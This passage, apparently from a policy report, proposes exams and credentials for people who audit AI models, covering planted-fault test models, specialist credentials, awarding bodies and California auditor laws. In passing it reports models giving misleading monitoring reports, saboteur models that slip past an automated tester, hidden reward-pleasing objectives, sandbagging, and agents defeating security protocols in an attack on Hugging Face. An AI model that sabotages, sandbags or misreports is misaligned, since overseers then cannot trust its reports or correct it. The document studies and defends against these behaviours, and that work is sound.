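Clean models can have natural faults. Bowman found that one of the clean models in his game had given a false and misleading report while monitoring another system. When a candidate reports an unexpected fault, the examiners should therefore rerun her test rather than assume a false alarm, and give her credit if the fault appears about as often as she claimed.

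Kane and colleagues' method might help examiners check the clean models beforehand. They train a model on blatant examples of a behaviour but let the training change only a small fraction of the adjustable weights. A model that already has the hidden tendency learns the behaviour more readily. When the researchers trained 5% of those weights, Qwen's tendency to invent code runs reached 64% of the level it reached with full training, whereas its tendency to lash out angrily did not increase. They haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and it can only check for behaviours that someone has thought of.

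### Keeping the cases secret

An exam case loses most of its value once candidates know the answer. Anyone can download the AuditBench models, and Anthropic has published a replica of the model from Marks and colleagues' game together with its training data. Even a list of possible faults would help a candidate cheat. AuditBench has 14 behaviours and allows ten guesses, so someone who had memorised the list could name ten without opening the model and include the correct one 71% of the time.

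Public sets are useful for practice, but the real exam needs unpublished faults, and candidates should be allowed to submit only one diagnosis per model. An exam held twice a year with 12 new models each time would use 24 models a year. The examiners could save some work by reusing a behaviour with a different trigger. For example, a model that is lenient with pupils who claim to be teachers could become one that is lenient with pupils who mention a deadline.

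Some cases will leak anyway, because candidates talk to each other. Examiners can watch for candidates who go straight to an obscure fault and for cases that suddenly become easier. They should retire any case that shows either sign and publish it as practice material.

### When assessors disagree about a diagnosis

The answer key records the fault the examiners planted, but an assessor still has to decide whether a candidate's description matches it. One of the AuditBench models becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. Some of the agents saw evidence of this and diagnosed sycophancy. An assessor might reasonably give half marks for that diagnosis. An over-enthusiastic model can look like one that is trying to please, but the two faults need different tests and probably different repairs.

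Assessors could also disagree about how deep a diagnosis has to go. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a replica of the model from Marks and colleagues' game and applied extra training that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. The replica disclosed 16 of its 52 peculiar behaviours, but never the objective that explained them, which was to please reward models. A candidate who handed in the same list would have identified many of the behaviours but not their cause.

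Raw agreement between assessors can look better than it is. Suppose that two assessors mark the same 100 findings. They both accept 60 and both reject 25. The first accepts another ten that the second rejects, and the second accepts five that the first rejects. They agree on 85%, but since the first accepts 70% of findings and the second 65%, they would agree on 56% by chance:

chance agreement = (0.70 × 0.65) + (0.30 × 0.35) = 0.56

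Cohen's kappa = (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.66

These numbers are illustrative. Taylor and colleagues used a single referee to decide whether guesses were right, and Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model, so neither study can show how often two human assessors would agree.

Small marking errors have large effects on who passes. If assessors wrongly reject 10% of correct findings, a competent candidate's success rate falls from 80% to 72% per case, and her chance of getting at least six of eight cases right falls from 80% to 60%. About 116 more of the 600 competent candidates would fail.

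Before the exam, the examiners should decide which wordings correctly identify the fault, which describe only its symptoms and which are wrong. Two assessors should mark each report separately, without knowing whose it is, and a third should settle disagreements. If assessors often disagree about a case during its trial, the examiners should rewrite the answer key or drop the case.

Examiners can mark part of the exam without using judgement. The candidate could predict how the model will answer 20 new prompts, as agents do in one of the experiments that Wang and colleagues reran. She could also write a test for the fault she suspects, which the examiners would run on the faulty model and on a clean copy. If the test distinguishes the two, she has probably understood the fault, even if she gives it a different name. Anthropic checked one of its agents in a similar way, and the agent's tests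 distinguished models with a planted behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs.

### When an AI agent can find the fault

AI agents may soon do most of the work of finding faults. With Shenoy and colleagues' technique, an agent identified the fault in AuditBench models 59% of the time. They report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the improvement may be small. The AuditBench agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and developers have since released much stronger models.

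If an agent found each fault 60% of the time (an illustrative figure), a candidate who copied its answers would have about a 32% chance of getting at least six of the eight right. That is more than six times the chance of a weak candidate working alone. Banning agents from the exam would prevent this, but would also test people under conditions they will rarely meet at work.

Treutlein and colleagues' game suggests that a person can still find sabotage that an automated tester fails to report. On its own, the tester flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, and almost always identified them in its notes on individual transcripts, but they were lost when it summarised thousands of transcripts. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

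As in the entry task, the examiners should supply the agent and run it alone on every case first. They should discard the cases it reliably solves, or at least not count them towards the six, and keep those in which it makes a confident mistake. One tool in AuditBench, which steers a model towards honesty, often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agents then wasted time on false leads. A good candidate would look for a reported fault in the model's ordinary behaviour before believing the report.

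The examiners would have to repeat this trial whenever a better agent came out. If they could no longer build cases that the agent failed, they should stop asking candidates to find faults and instead give them a mix of correct and incorrect reports from the agent, to see which ones they would sign.

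## Specialist credentials by domain, architecture and technique

An employer can trust a holder of the advanced credential to test and repair most AI systems alone. But in some work, a good generalist will miss faults that someone with specialist knowledge would catch. For example, she might find no rude or false replies from a companion chatbot, which people use as a friend or partner, but not notice that it makes lonely users feel guilty for logging off.

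A specialist credential could cover a domain (such as health or cybersecurity), an architecture (such as multi-agent systems or robots), or a technique (such as red-teaming or statistical evaluation). This proposed division is useful mainly because the three kinds of credential would probably go out of date at different speeds.

### How long each kind would stay useful

A domain credential covers the harm AI can do in one field and the law that applies there. Most of this knowledge changes slowly, since the damage from an overdose, for example, doesn't depend on which chatbot recommended it. But *Becoming a Specialist* (2022), a chapter by the executive officer of the American Board of Professional Psychology (ABPP), reports an estimate that what a psychologist needs to know in a specialty may double every seven or eight years. At that rate, a specialist who stopped learning would know about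 three-quarters of the current material after three years.

An architecture credential could age much faster. The nearest evidence comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, which certifies people in its own technology. In April 2024 AWS closed its specialty certifications in data analytics, databases and the business software SAP. It then set 31 March 2026 as the last exam date for its machine-learning specialty. But it kept its security specialty and added material on generative AI.

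This fits the idea that domains outlast technologies, but AWS sells cloud services and may have commercial reasons to rearrange its certificates. It also still certifies people in machine learning under other names. It recommended its machine-learning engineer exam as one alternative for holders of the closed specialty, and AWS (2026) was already replacing that exam with a new version in September 2026.

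Robots would be a better subject for an architecture credential than language models, which are a poor choice at present because most practitioners work on them and the general exams already cover them. A robot that misunderstands an instruction can crush somebody's hand, and the tester can't undo the injury. Much of what she needs to know about force, sensors and emergency stops would remain true if the robot's model were replaced.

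Techniques vary the most in how quickly they age. The statistics of evaluation hardly age. Fine-tuning, or further training of a model's weights, may soon need less human skill, since the agents tested by Chen and colleagues already devised better repairs than those human researchers proposed. Software can also do much of the searching in red-teaming, though people still have to decide which failures matter. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, relies on tools that researchers keep replacing. Shenoy and colleagues claimed to have beaten the best tool in AuditBench the same year AuditBench appeared.

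The American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS) oversees the boards that certify American doctors. Its *General Policy on Certification by Medical Specialty Boards* (2023) requires a subspecialty to have an identifiable body of knowledge, which may include procedural skills but can't consist only of training in a technical skill.

The same rule would suit AI. A credential in one interpretability tool would be worthless once people stopped using the tool, but someone who knows how such tools produce misleading results can apply that knowledge to the next one. A short practical badge is enough for skill with a single tool. AWS has launched one for AI agents, and candidates earn it by building and troubleshooting systems in a live AWS environment.

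### The six endorsements proposed for auditors

Brundage and colleagues, who proposed tiered certifications for auditors of frontier AI, also suggested specialty endorsements in six subjects. They named the subjects but set no requirements, so the descriptions below are interpretations.

| Endorsement | Closest kind | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Domain | Well. The holder knows which answers could help somebody make a biological weapon |
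| Cybersecurity | Domain | Well, although breaking into systems is also a technique |
| Information security | Domain | Partly. Protecting models and user data from theft depends more on the company than on how a model behaves |
| Capability evaluation | Technique | Partly. Testers use several techniques to find out what a model can do |
| Alignment | None | Poorly. Making a model pursue the goals its developers intended is an aim of testing, diagnosis and repair alike |
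| Control | None | Poorly. Preventing harm from a model that may have the wrong goals takes monitoring, restricted access and knowledge of the domain |

Alignment would be a confusing specialty for AI behaviour practitioners. Much of the general credential already covers whether a model does what its developers want, so a separate certificate would imply that practitioners without it can't judge this. An alignment specialty may make more sense for auditors, because some of them will mainly examine how a company is run.

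None of the six endorsements is for an architecture, perhaps because frontier auditors would examine a few similar systems. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover four categories of risk, but none of their endorsements is specifically about the category that includes addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. A credential in companion chatbots would help to fill that gap.

### How medicine and psychology create specialties

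Only doctors with a general certificate can earn a subspecialty certificate from a member board of the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS). General training takes at least three years and the subspecialty at least one more. ABMS (2025) lists two years of subspecialty training for child and adolescent psychiatry and three for cardiovascular disease.

A board that wants to open a subspecialty must commit to evaluating how it affects general training and practice in the board's own field and in other boards' fields. This safeguard is valuable because a new specialty can make generalists look unqualified for work they already do well. The board must also announce its plan six months before the meeting that will consider it, and a supermajority of ABMS's directors must approve.

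ABMS (2023) requires an entirely new specialty board to have a validated outline of its field and training distinct from what existing boards require. The board's business plan must estimate how many doctors practise in the field, how many will take the exams and what they will pay. Anyone may comment for at least 90 days, though not anonymously. A board that ABMS turns down must wait two years to reapply. CPME, the podiatrists' council, is similarly strict. Its *Specialty Board Eligibility Application Requirements* (2025) puts the burden of proof on the applicant, even if the council recognised that board in the past.

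ABMS asks for an explanation of how a new field serves patients, but its list of requirements doesn't include evidence that specialists get better results. An AI scheme should require that evidence, which would be fairly easy to collect by testing practitioners on models with deliberately planted faults.

Psychology is a more useful model for the examination itself. According to *Becoming a Specialist*, the general licence depends on education, experience and a knowledge test, whereas ABPP's specialty boards review a psychologist's work. Most candidates submit practice samples, such as recordings of sessions or written cases, then take an oral exam of about three hours in which they explain what they did and why. Forensic psychologists and neuropsychologists must pass a multiple-choice exam first.

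The American Board of Professional Psychology (ABPP) began certifying specialists in 1947, but the profession adopted a common definition of a specialty only in 2011, according to ABPP's *The Psychology Taxonomy* (2024). The definition refers to services for "specified problems and populations", which fits domains better than architectures or techniques. The article also sets out four levels of specialty training, from brief exposure to a major area of study, which should generally take up at least 80% of a postdoctoral programme. An AI scheme needs a similar distinction so that people who have only briefly tested medical chatbots can't claim to specialise in health.

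### When to open a specialty, and when to close it

The criteria below are a proposal that adapts these rules.

| Criterion | What the proposers must show | What to do if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| A distinct body of knowledge | An outline that overlaps little with the general exams | Add the missing topics to the general exams |
| Errors a generalist would make | Specialists find clearly more faults than advanced holders in the same cases | Offer a short course |
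| Enough candidates | A list of people who intend to apply at the likely fee | Find a sponsor or wait |
| Enough examiners | Assessors from several employers, so that nobody examines a colleague | Train examiners from a related profession |
| A closing date | A plan for existing holders if the specialty closes | Don't open it |

To test for errors, the certifying body could give ten cases to 20 holders of the advanced credential and 20 people with long experience of the proposed specialty. If the generalists found 50% of the faults and the others 80%, a separate credential might be worthwhile. If the figures were 75% and 80%, the difference could easily be chance. (All the numbers in these examples are illustrative.)

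The number of candidates matters because most of the costs are fixed. Suppose the upkeep of a specialty costs $200,000 a year, mainly for writing cases and training new models with planted faults:

cost per candidate = yearly upkeep / number of candidates

With 40 candidates a year, each would pay $5,000, compared with $500 if there were 400. If the higher fee put off half of the 40, the remaining 20 would owe $10,000 each.

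Examiners' time is an additional cost that grows with the number of candidates. If two examiners each spent three hours reading a candidate's cases and three hours questioning her, they would spend 12 hours in total. At $150 an hour, that would add $1,800 to each fee. The 40 candidates would need 480 hours a year, or 12 examiners giving 40 hours each.

Forty candidates may be realistic. ABPP received nearly 1,000 applications a year for 15 specialties, an average of about 65 each, in a much larger and older profession. ABPP probably saves money by examining most candidates on their own cases, because it doesn't have to write those cases itself. A small AI specialty could do the same, and would then need fewer planted-fault models. If the specialty protects the public from a rare catastrophe, governments and laboratories could reasonably pay for it even if few people take the exam.

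Each specialty should close on a set date unless its supporters can justify it again. For example, the limit could be five years for a domain, three for a technique and two for an architecture. Psychology has a precedent for this too. The Society of Counseling Psychology's *2012 CRSPPP Petition* (2012) uses the same form for a specialty's first recognition and for its renewal. Specialties must submit an updated training outline a year before they petition for renewal, according to the Council of Specialties in Professional Psychology's *CoS-Approved Taxonomies for Recognized Specialties*.

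A review can restructure a specialty instead of closing or renewing it. The American Board of Professional Psychology's *Shifting to a Specialty and Subspecialty Developmental Model* describes how psychoanalysts, when they petitioned for renewal, turned their specialty into a subspecialty of a broader one. An AI scheme could merge two specialties, or move the content of one into the general exams once every practitioner needed it. If it closed a specialty, it could follow AWS, which stops offering the exam but keeps existing certificates valid until they expire.

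The scheme would also have to open specialties faster than psychologists do, because an architecture specialty that took three years to open might be obsolete before anyone earned the credential. Addiction psychology became ABPP's 16th specialty board after a three-year effort, according to Nova Southeastern University's *College of Psychology Instrumental in Creating APA Specialty Board*.

### Requirements for three specialties

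The requirements below are a proposal, with illustrative numbers. Candidates already hold the advanced credential or are working towards it.

| Requirement | Companion chatbots | Multi-agent systems | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory: a written exam | Emotional dependence, signs of suicidal crisis, child development, privacy and consumer law | How errors spread, shared memory, permissions, collusion, isolation of networks | What each method measures, correlation and causation, false alarms, when a simpler test would do |
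| Three supervised cases | A simulated relationship lasting several weeks; a crisis test designed with a clinician; a repair that reduces dependence without making the chatbot cold | A joint failure traced to its origin; an isolated test of several agents; a repair retested with more agents | A diagnosis confirmed by changing the model's internals; a comparison of two unrelated methods; a case in which the method revealed nothing useful |
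| Track record | A confirmed fault in a real product, with a follow-up six months later | Work on two different systems in the past year | A finding that an outsider has reproduced, with a list of failed attempts |
| Practical test | Four chatbots with faults that emerge over long conversations | Four groups of agents that fail together, although each agent passes alone | Four faulty models, with some misleading readings from the tools |
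| Closing date unless renewed | Five years | Two years | Three years |

Each practical test also includes one system with no faults, and a candidate must find at least three of the four faults in the others. At the detection rates assumed for the general exam, 18% of weak candidates would find that many. Four faults are too few to decide the result alone, so candidates then take a three-hour oral exam on their own cases.

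The test on companion chatbots should catch candidates who rely on short conversations. Suppose a chatbot begins to discourage users from seeing their friends in 15% of conversations, but only after 50 messages. A tester who runs 1,000 conversations of ten messages will never see it. One who runs 20 conversations of 100 messages has a 96% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.96), with a fifth as many messages.

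Simulated users may not behave like lonely people, so the candidate should say how much her results depend on using simulated users. She shouldn't experiment on people in crisis to find out. The clinician helps her recognise a dangerous reply, but the credential doesn't qualify her to treat anyone.

Multi-agent systems are hard to test partly because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of agents. A group of n agents can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five agents can form ten, and the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident could have formed about 719,400. Nobody can test that many pairs separately, so a specialist has to know which shared channels to watch and how to limit them.

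She also has to recognise when several agents are no safer than one. If three checkers each catch 80% of errors independently, together they catch 99.2% (1 − 0.2³). If they are copies of the same model and miss the same errors, together they still catch only 80%.

In one exam case, a company uses one agent to summarise payment requests and another to pay them. The first leaves out the words "awaiting approval", and the second pays any request without a warning. Each agent seems to work properly when the candidate tests it alone. To pass, she has to find the faulty handover, then predict what will happen if the company adds a third agent. She doesn't need to know any particular software for building agents, because questions about that would go out of date fastest.

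In interpretability, the most common mistake may be trusting a tool that sounds more accurate than it is. A detector might flag 95% of a model's deceptive answers and only 5% of its honest ones. If 1% of answers are deceptive, then 10,000 answers include 100 deceptive ones and 9,900 honest ones. The detector would flag 95 of the deceptive answers and 495 of the honest ones, so most of the answers it flags would be honest.

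share of flagged answers that are deceptive = 95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

A candidate who reported every flagged answer as a lie would be wrong five times out of six. She should look for independent evidence, for example by suppressing the internal pattern that the detector measures and checking whether the model deceives less often. This wouldn't be conclusive, because suppressing the pattern might damage the model in other ways, so she should also suppress an unrelated pattern for comparison.

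The examiners should plant the faults by several methods, as in the general exam. If software can eventually run the tools and interpret the results reliably, the specialty should close or become a test of whether candidates can spot the software's mistakes.

### The biosecurity expert who has never trained a model

An AI laboratory might ask a microbiologist who has spent 20 years working with dangerous pathogens and advising governments on biological weapons whether its new model could help a terrorist. She can tell that one of the model's long, confident answers is nonsense and that a dull one contains the step a terrorist was missing. A generalist might misjudge both. But the microbiologist has never trained a model, so she couldn't pass the advanced exam without a great deal of study.

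There is a good argument for giving her a specialist credential anyway. Few people understand biological weapons, and fewer would spend a year on supervised practice to test chatbots. The medical comparison is also imperfect, because doctors share years of training before they specialise, while AI behaviour practitioners come from many backgrounds.

But her expertise doesn't protect her from mistakes about the model. Suppose she asks 200 dangerous questions and gets only refusals. She reports that the model is safe, not knowing that a separate filter blocked the questions before the model saw them. The company then switches the filter off for a trusted customer, and the model answers. The refusals might also have misled her because the model was sandbagging, or because her wording was easier to refuse than a terrorist's would be. A practitioner with the advanced credential should think of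 these possibilities.

A specialist credential should therefore require the advanced one, because a laboratory may rely on the specialist credential when its holder works alone. The microbiologist can still contribute. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation take limited roles in audits, and they expect audit teams to include experts in subjects such as biological weapons. An AI scheme could list her as a "domain adviser" after a short assessment of safe working and reporting. She would help write the test questions and judge how dangerous the answers were. An advanced practitioner would design and run the test, and each would sign her own part of the report.

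At first, hardly anyone will qualify in both AI behaviour and biosecurity, so a biosecurity credential may have too few candidates and examiners to open. Until it does, practitioners could work in pairs with biosecurity advisers. The certifying body could study their cases to see which mistakes practitioners keep making without the adviser's help, and use these to decide what a specialist exam should cover. It would have to guard the cases carefully, since a correct answer key could be useful to a terrorist.

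People who want both credentials should be able to work towards them at the same time. ABPP lets students apply early and file evidence as they complete each stage of training, though they still have to meet the full standard. Nearly 60% of its applicants now start this way. A trainee in AI behaviour could likewise count a supervised case on a companion chatbot towards both the advanced and specialist credentials, but would receive the specialist one only once she had earned the advanced one.

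## Who should award the credentials

Someone has to write the exams, decide who passes and answer for those decisions. Any organisation that does this will sometimes have a reason to judge candidates wrongly. For example, a company that also sells courses gains when its students pass, and failing newcomers may benefit an association of existing practitioners.

### What ISO/IEC 17024 requires

ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people, specifies how a body should reach and defend its decisions, but not what a certified person should know. The requirements below come from its 2012 edition.

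The certification body must keep looking for threats to its impartiality and remove or reduce any it finds. It must also balance the involvement of interested groups. In AI, a single laboratory might employ a third of the candidates, lend the models used in the exam and pay for part of the scheme. The body would have to document each of these ties and show how it was dealing with the threat to its impartiality. It might, for instance, exclude that laboratory's staff from decisions about their colleagues and competitors.

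The standard allows one legal entity to both train and certify people, but treats this as a threat to impartiality. The certifying body may not require its own course if an equivalent one exists, or suggest that taking its course gives candidates an advantage. Examiners normally have to wait two years before assessing someone they trained. BABL AI offers people who took its course priority access to its certification exam, which would be hard to reconcile with these rules. The clinic suggested earlier for candidates without a job in AI would also count as training, so a university or charity should run it instead of the certifying body.

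Assessment must follow a documented scheme based on a job analysis, and the certifying body must keep records of how each candidate met the requirements. Whoever makes the final decision must not have trained or examined the candidate. This would change the procedure proposed for the advanced credential, in which a three-person panel questions the candidate and then decides. Because questioning is a form of examination, the panel should only recommend a result, and someone else should read the file and decide.

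Candidates must also be able to appeal to people who had no part in the original decision. Some appeals are easy to settle if the exam uses models with planted faults. If a candidate lost marks for a false alarm, a new assessor can rerun the candidate's prompts on the same model and see whether the reported fault appears. The body would have to keep every exam model, with its exact settings, until the appeal period ended.

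### Who checks the certifier?

Any certifier can claim to follow ISO/IEC 17024. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, checks the claim by reading the certifier's procedures and watching it assess people. In September 2025 the UK government found that no existing certification in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

Since then, most of the visible progress has been in certifying companies. UKAS announced that seven certification bodies were close to accreditation for checking companies' AI management systems, and that 12 more had applications under way. But this work falls under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and an auditor checking how a company governs its AI doesn't test whether its employees can diagnose a model. No organisation appears to have announced UKAS accreditation for certifying individual AI assurance practitioners.

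A new AI scheme couldn't be accredited at launch, because an accreditor must first see it assess real candidates. The certifying body should tell its first candidates, before they pay, that the scheme is not yet accredited. The accreditor would also need technical help. UKAS set up an advisory committee and hired specialists for its work on management systems, but it would need different specialists to judge an exam that uses models with deliberately planted faults. Without them, it could confirm that the examiners followed their procedure, but not that the faults were worth finding.

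### Five possible awarding bodies

The ratings in this table are judgements, based partly on how similar bodies work in other occupations.

| Awarding body | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing professional body | Good on ethics and discipline, weaker on frontier models | Fair, but it depends on members' fees | Fairly fast | Good with employers and governments |
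| New independent board | As good as the people it recruits | Potentially the best, if no funder dominates | Slow to start, then fast | It has to earn this |
| AI laboratories together | The best | The worst | The fastest | Poor outside the industry |
| Government agency | Weak at first | Good towards companies, but exposed to politics | Slow | Strong legal authority |
| Publicly backed overseer | It has to recruit experts | Good, if a compulsory levy pays for it | The slowest, because it needs a law | Strong |

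A professional body such as BCS already has members, a code of conduct and a way to handle complaints, so it could open a register within months. But a register set up that quickly may provide little evidence of practical skill, as the IST register shows by relying mainly on applications and referees. Building an exam would take a professional body nearly as long as anyone else.

The AI laboratories have the best examiners and the most realistic cases. They could also make the credential valuable immediately by asking for it in job advertisements. However, if they awarded it, they would be choosing the people who may later have to criticise them. A tester who had embarrassed one of the laboratories might reasonably worry about her next exam. Competing laboratories could also face challenges under competition law if they jointly decided whom to treat as qualified.

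Malta tried an early form of state approval in 2018, when it created the Malta Digital Innovation Authority and a law under which the authority registers "systems auditors". These auditors originally checked blockchain systems whose owners wanted a state certificate, and the authority later extended its certification to AI. The authority considers applicant auditors' expertise before approving them, then expects them to audit against its published control objectives.

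Malta's model gives clients one official list and one place to complain. Its early focus on blockchain, though, shows the risk of building a public institution around whichever technology is attracting attention. An auditor who can check a system against known objectives may also still miss a fault that nobody has described.

Even a simple public register, with no exam, can be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports a state agency's estimate that a 2025 version of the state's register of AI auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. As an illustration, if 524 organisations joined (the number of companies the UK government counted in the British AI assurance market) and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay about $9,500 to $19,000 a year.

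### The model of America's audit regulator

Brundage and colleagues' second recommendation is a publicly backed overseer like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It is a non-profit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. Audit firms must register with the PCAOB before auditing listed companies. It sets auditing standards and can fine or bar firms and individuals. It also inspects the work of the firms with the most listed clients every year, and that of smaller firms at least once every three years.

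The funding and membership rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees US auditors, would suit an AI overseer well. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so an audit firm can't threaten to take its business elsewhere. Only two of its five board members may be accountants. An AI overseer could charge developers in proportion to their revenue and limit the number of board seats for people from AI laboratories.

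But the PCAOB doesn't decide who becomes an accountant. A professional institute writes the accountancy exam, and state boards grant the licences. An overseer of this kind would therefore be a poor substitute for an awarding body, but it could inspect the work that certified people do for real clients, which examiners can't do.

Such an overseer would also need political support to start and survive. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC. The provision was removed in the Senate, but an AI overseer without the PCAOB's two decades of history might be easier to abolish.

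A new independent board that follows ISO/IEC 17024 from the start would probably be the best body to certify AI behaviour practitioners. A professional body could lend it offices and a complaints procedure for the first two years, and laboratories could contribute exam cases. A board of 11, for example, might have three practitioners from different laboratories, three who work outside the laboratories, two specialists in examinations, and three people who rely on practitioners' reports, such as a hospital manager or an insurer. The laboratory staff could warn the other members about unrealistic cases but couldn't lower the pass mark by themselves. If a country later created an oversight body, it could inspect both the board and the firms that employed certified people.

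The laboratories could probably run an exam sooner than an independent board, which would begin with no reputation. But a credential is more useful to outsiders if the companies being tested don't control it, and it would be difficult to take control away from them later.

### Britain's consortium

In Britain, the professional body BCS is leading the preparatory work through the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which the government launched in June 2026. The other founding organisations are UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute (which researches the effects of AI on society) and the Chartered Quality Institute. Two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Dame Wendy Hall, are also members. Emma McGuigan chairs the consortium, and the trade association techUK runs an advisory group for industry.

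The consortium has an initial term of one year. Besides the code of ethics and competence framework that the roadmap asked for, it will map the information that assurance providers need from their clients and encourage sectors to work together. Its vice-chair, BCS chief executive Sharron Gunn, said the consortium's duty was to create a profession that would "ultimately" have registrations and certifications. The consortium has not yet announced an exam, a set of levels or an awarding body.

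The founding members know a great deal about standards, measurement and accreditation, which should help with the rules for a certifying body. But the group has too few people who test frontier models for a living. The UK's AI Security Institute isn't a founding member, although the consortium also has observers. If the skills framework comes mainly from people who audit management systems, it could easily underrate diagnosis and repair.

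BCS would also benefit if the consortium recommended registration through BCS's own register. It is still a reasonable choice to lead the first year, because it knows how to run a register and somebody has to do the work. The government could limit this conflict of interest by publishing the finished framework and inviting any qualified organisation to apply to award credentials based on it.

UKAS has a milder version of the same conflict, because it is helping to shape the profession and could later have to judge whether a certifier meets the accreditation standard. Keeping its advisers and assessors separate should be enough, since UKAS wouldn't decide which individuals pass.

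### What California's laws test

California has gone further than Britain by passing laws about AI auditors, but neither of its two main laws provides for testing individuals. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember who wrote one of them, said the industry couldn't be expected to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

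AB 1405 creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, only those on it may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which checks the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) allows a person, partnership or corporation to register. Although the law's term is "registration", it will work as a licence for that kind of audit.

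But the licence doesn't require an exam. Auditors send the state their contact details, any certifications they hold, a description of their services and the procedure they follow. They also have to explain the basis for any claims that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The state publishes this information with a statement that it doesn't endorse the auditor. A careful client might learn something from the explanation of methods, but an auditor can write a good explanation without being good at auditing.

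AB 1405 requires the people assigned to an audit to have the necessary knowledge and skills "collectively". This allows for teams of specialists, as ISO/IEC 42006 does for audits of management systems. But a firm judges whether its own team meets the requirement unless someone complains and the state investigates. California could tighten this without another law, because AB 1405 lets the responsible agency adopt additional professional standards, including standards of competence.

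The independence rules bar an auditor from evaluating her own work or having interests that would reasonably be expected to impair her judgement, although normal payment for the audit doesn't count. An audit firm can't assign someone to an audit if she worked for the company in the past 12 months and had material responsibility for what is being audited. Accountants and accountancy firms licensed in California can satisfy these requirements by following their own professional rules.

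Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars the people doing an audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in it, so an evaluator can apply as soon as their work on the audit ends.

The second law, SB 813, adds a voluntary upper tier. The state can designate an auditor as an "independent verification organisation" if it has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether the organisation employs or engages people with "sufficient technical expertise", stays independent of the companies it assesses and manages its conflicts of interest. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

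The law doesn't define sufficient expertise, so a credential for individuals could be most useful here. The agency could accept advanced or specialist credentials as one form of evidence about an organisation's staff. It should accept other evidence too, or the voluntary credential would become compulsory for anyone who wanted to work at a designated organisation.

Legislators changed their minds several times about who should designate the certifying bodies. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill let the Attorney General designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms. If a model certified by one of these bodies later injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version had a new state commission designate the bodies, and the final law gives that role to the existing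 Government Operations Agency. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't settle it.

The early version would have given the private bodies great power, because a lenient body could have protected its clients in court. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed the removal of the commission in August 2026 but still considered a framework for a single state premature. It also welcomed a clarification that developers don't have to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit to operate in California.

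### The September order and the November report

Newsom soon decided the timetable was too slow. On 18 September he issued California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which referred to AI agents that had worked alone and together to defeat companies' security protocols. The new dates below come from Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

| Step | Deadline in the laws | Deadline in the order |
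|---|---|---|
| Recommendations on stronger rules | None | 16 November 2026 |
| Criteria for verification organisations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Main work on the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |

The law firm's summary published by Mondaq gives two dates for the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027, and the later one matches the other account. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029.

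A credential for AI behaviour practitioners couldn't be ready for the May deadline. BACB needed eight months for its job analysis alone, even though it was revising an existing exam. The agency will have to start with other evidence of expertise, such as past evaluations. SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, so it could add a credential once someone had built and tested one.

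The recommendations arrived on time. The report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Newsom released it two days later. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists four outside experts who advised on it: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford University.

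The report proposes requiring major developers to have their models independently tested throughout training, development and deployment. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed verification organisations would turn them into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or technical expertise. This would require new legislation, which legislators can't introduce until they return on 7 December.

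These licences would also go to organisations, and neither news account mentions an exam for the people who do the testing. An advantage of licensing organisations rather than individuals is that a firm can still hire and supervise a talented newcomer. But a regulator that can close a firm for lack of expertise needs a way to measure expertise, and a practical exam might be better evidence than doctorates or years of experience.

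### Evaluators paid by the companies they assess

Testing a frontier model requires access and computing power, and the developer often controls both. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Its findings were unflattering to OpenAI, so there is little sign that the credits softened them. But an evaluator with less money and no free credits might not have been able to investigate.

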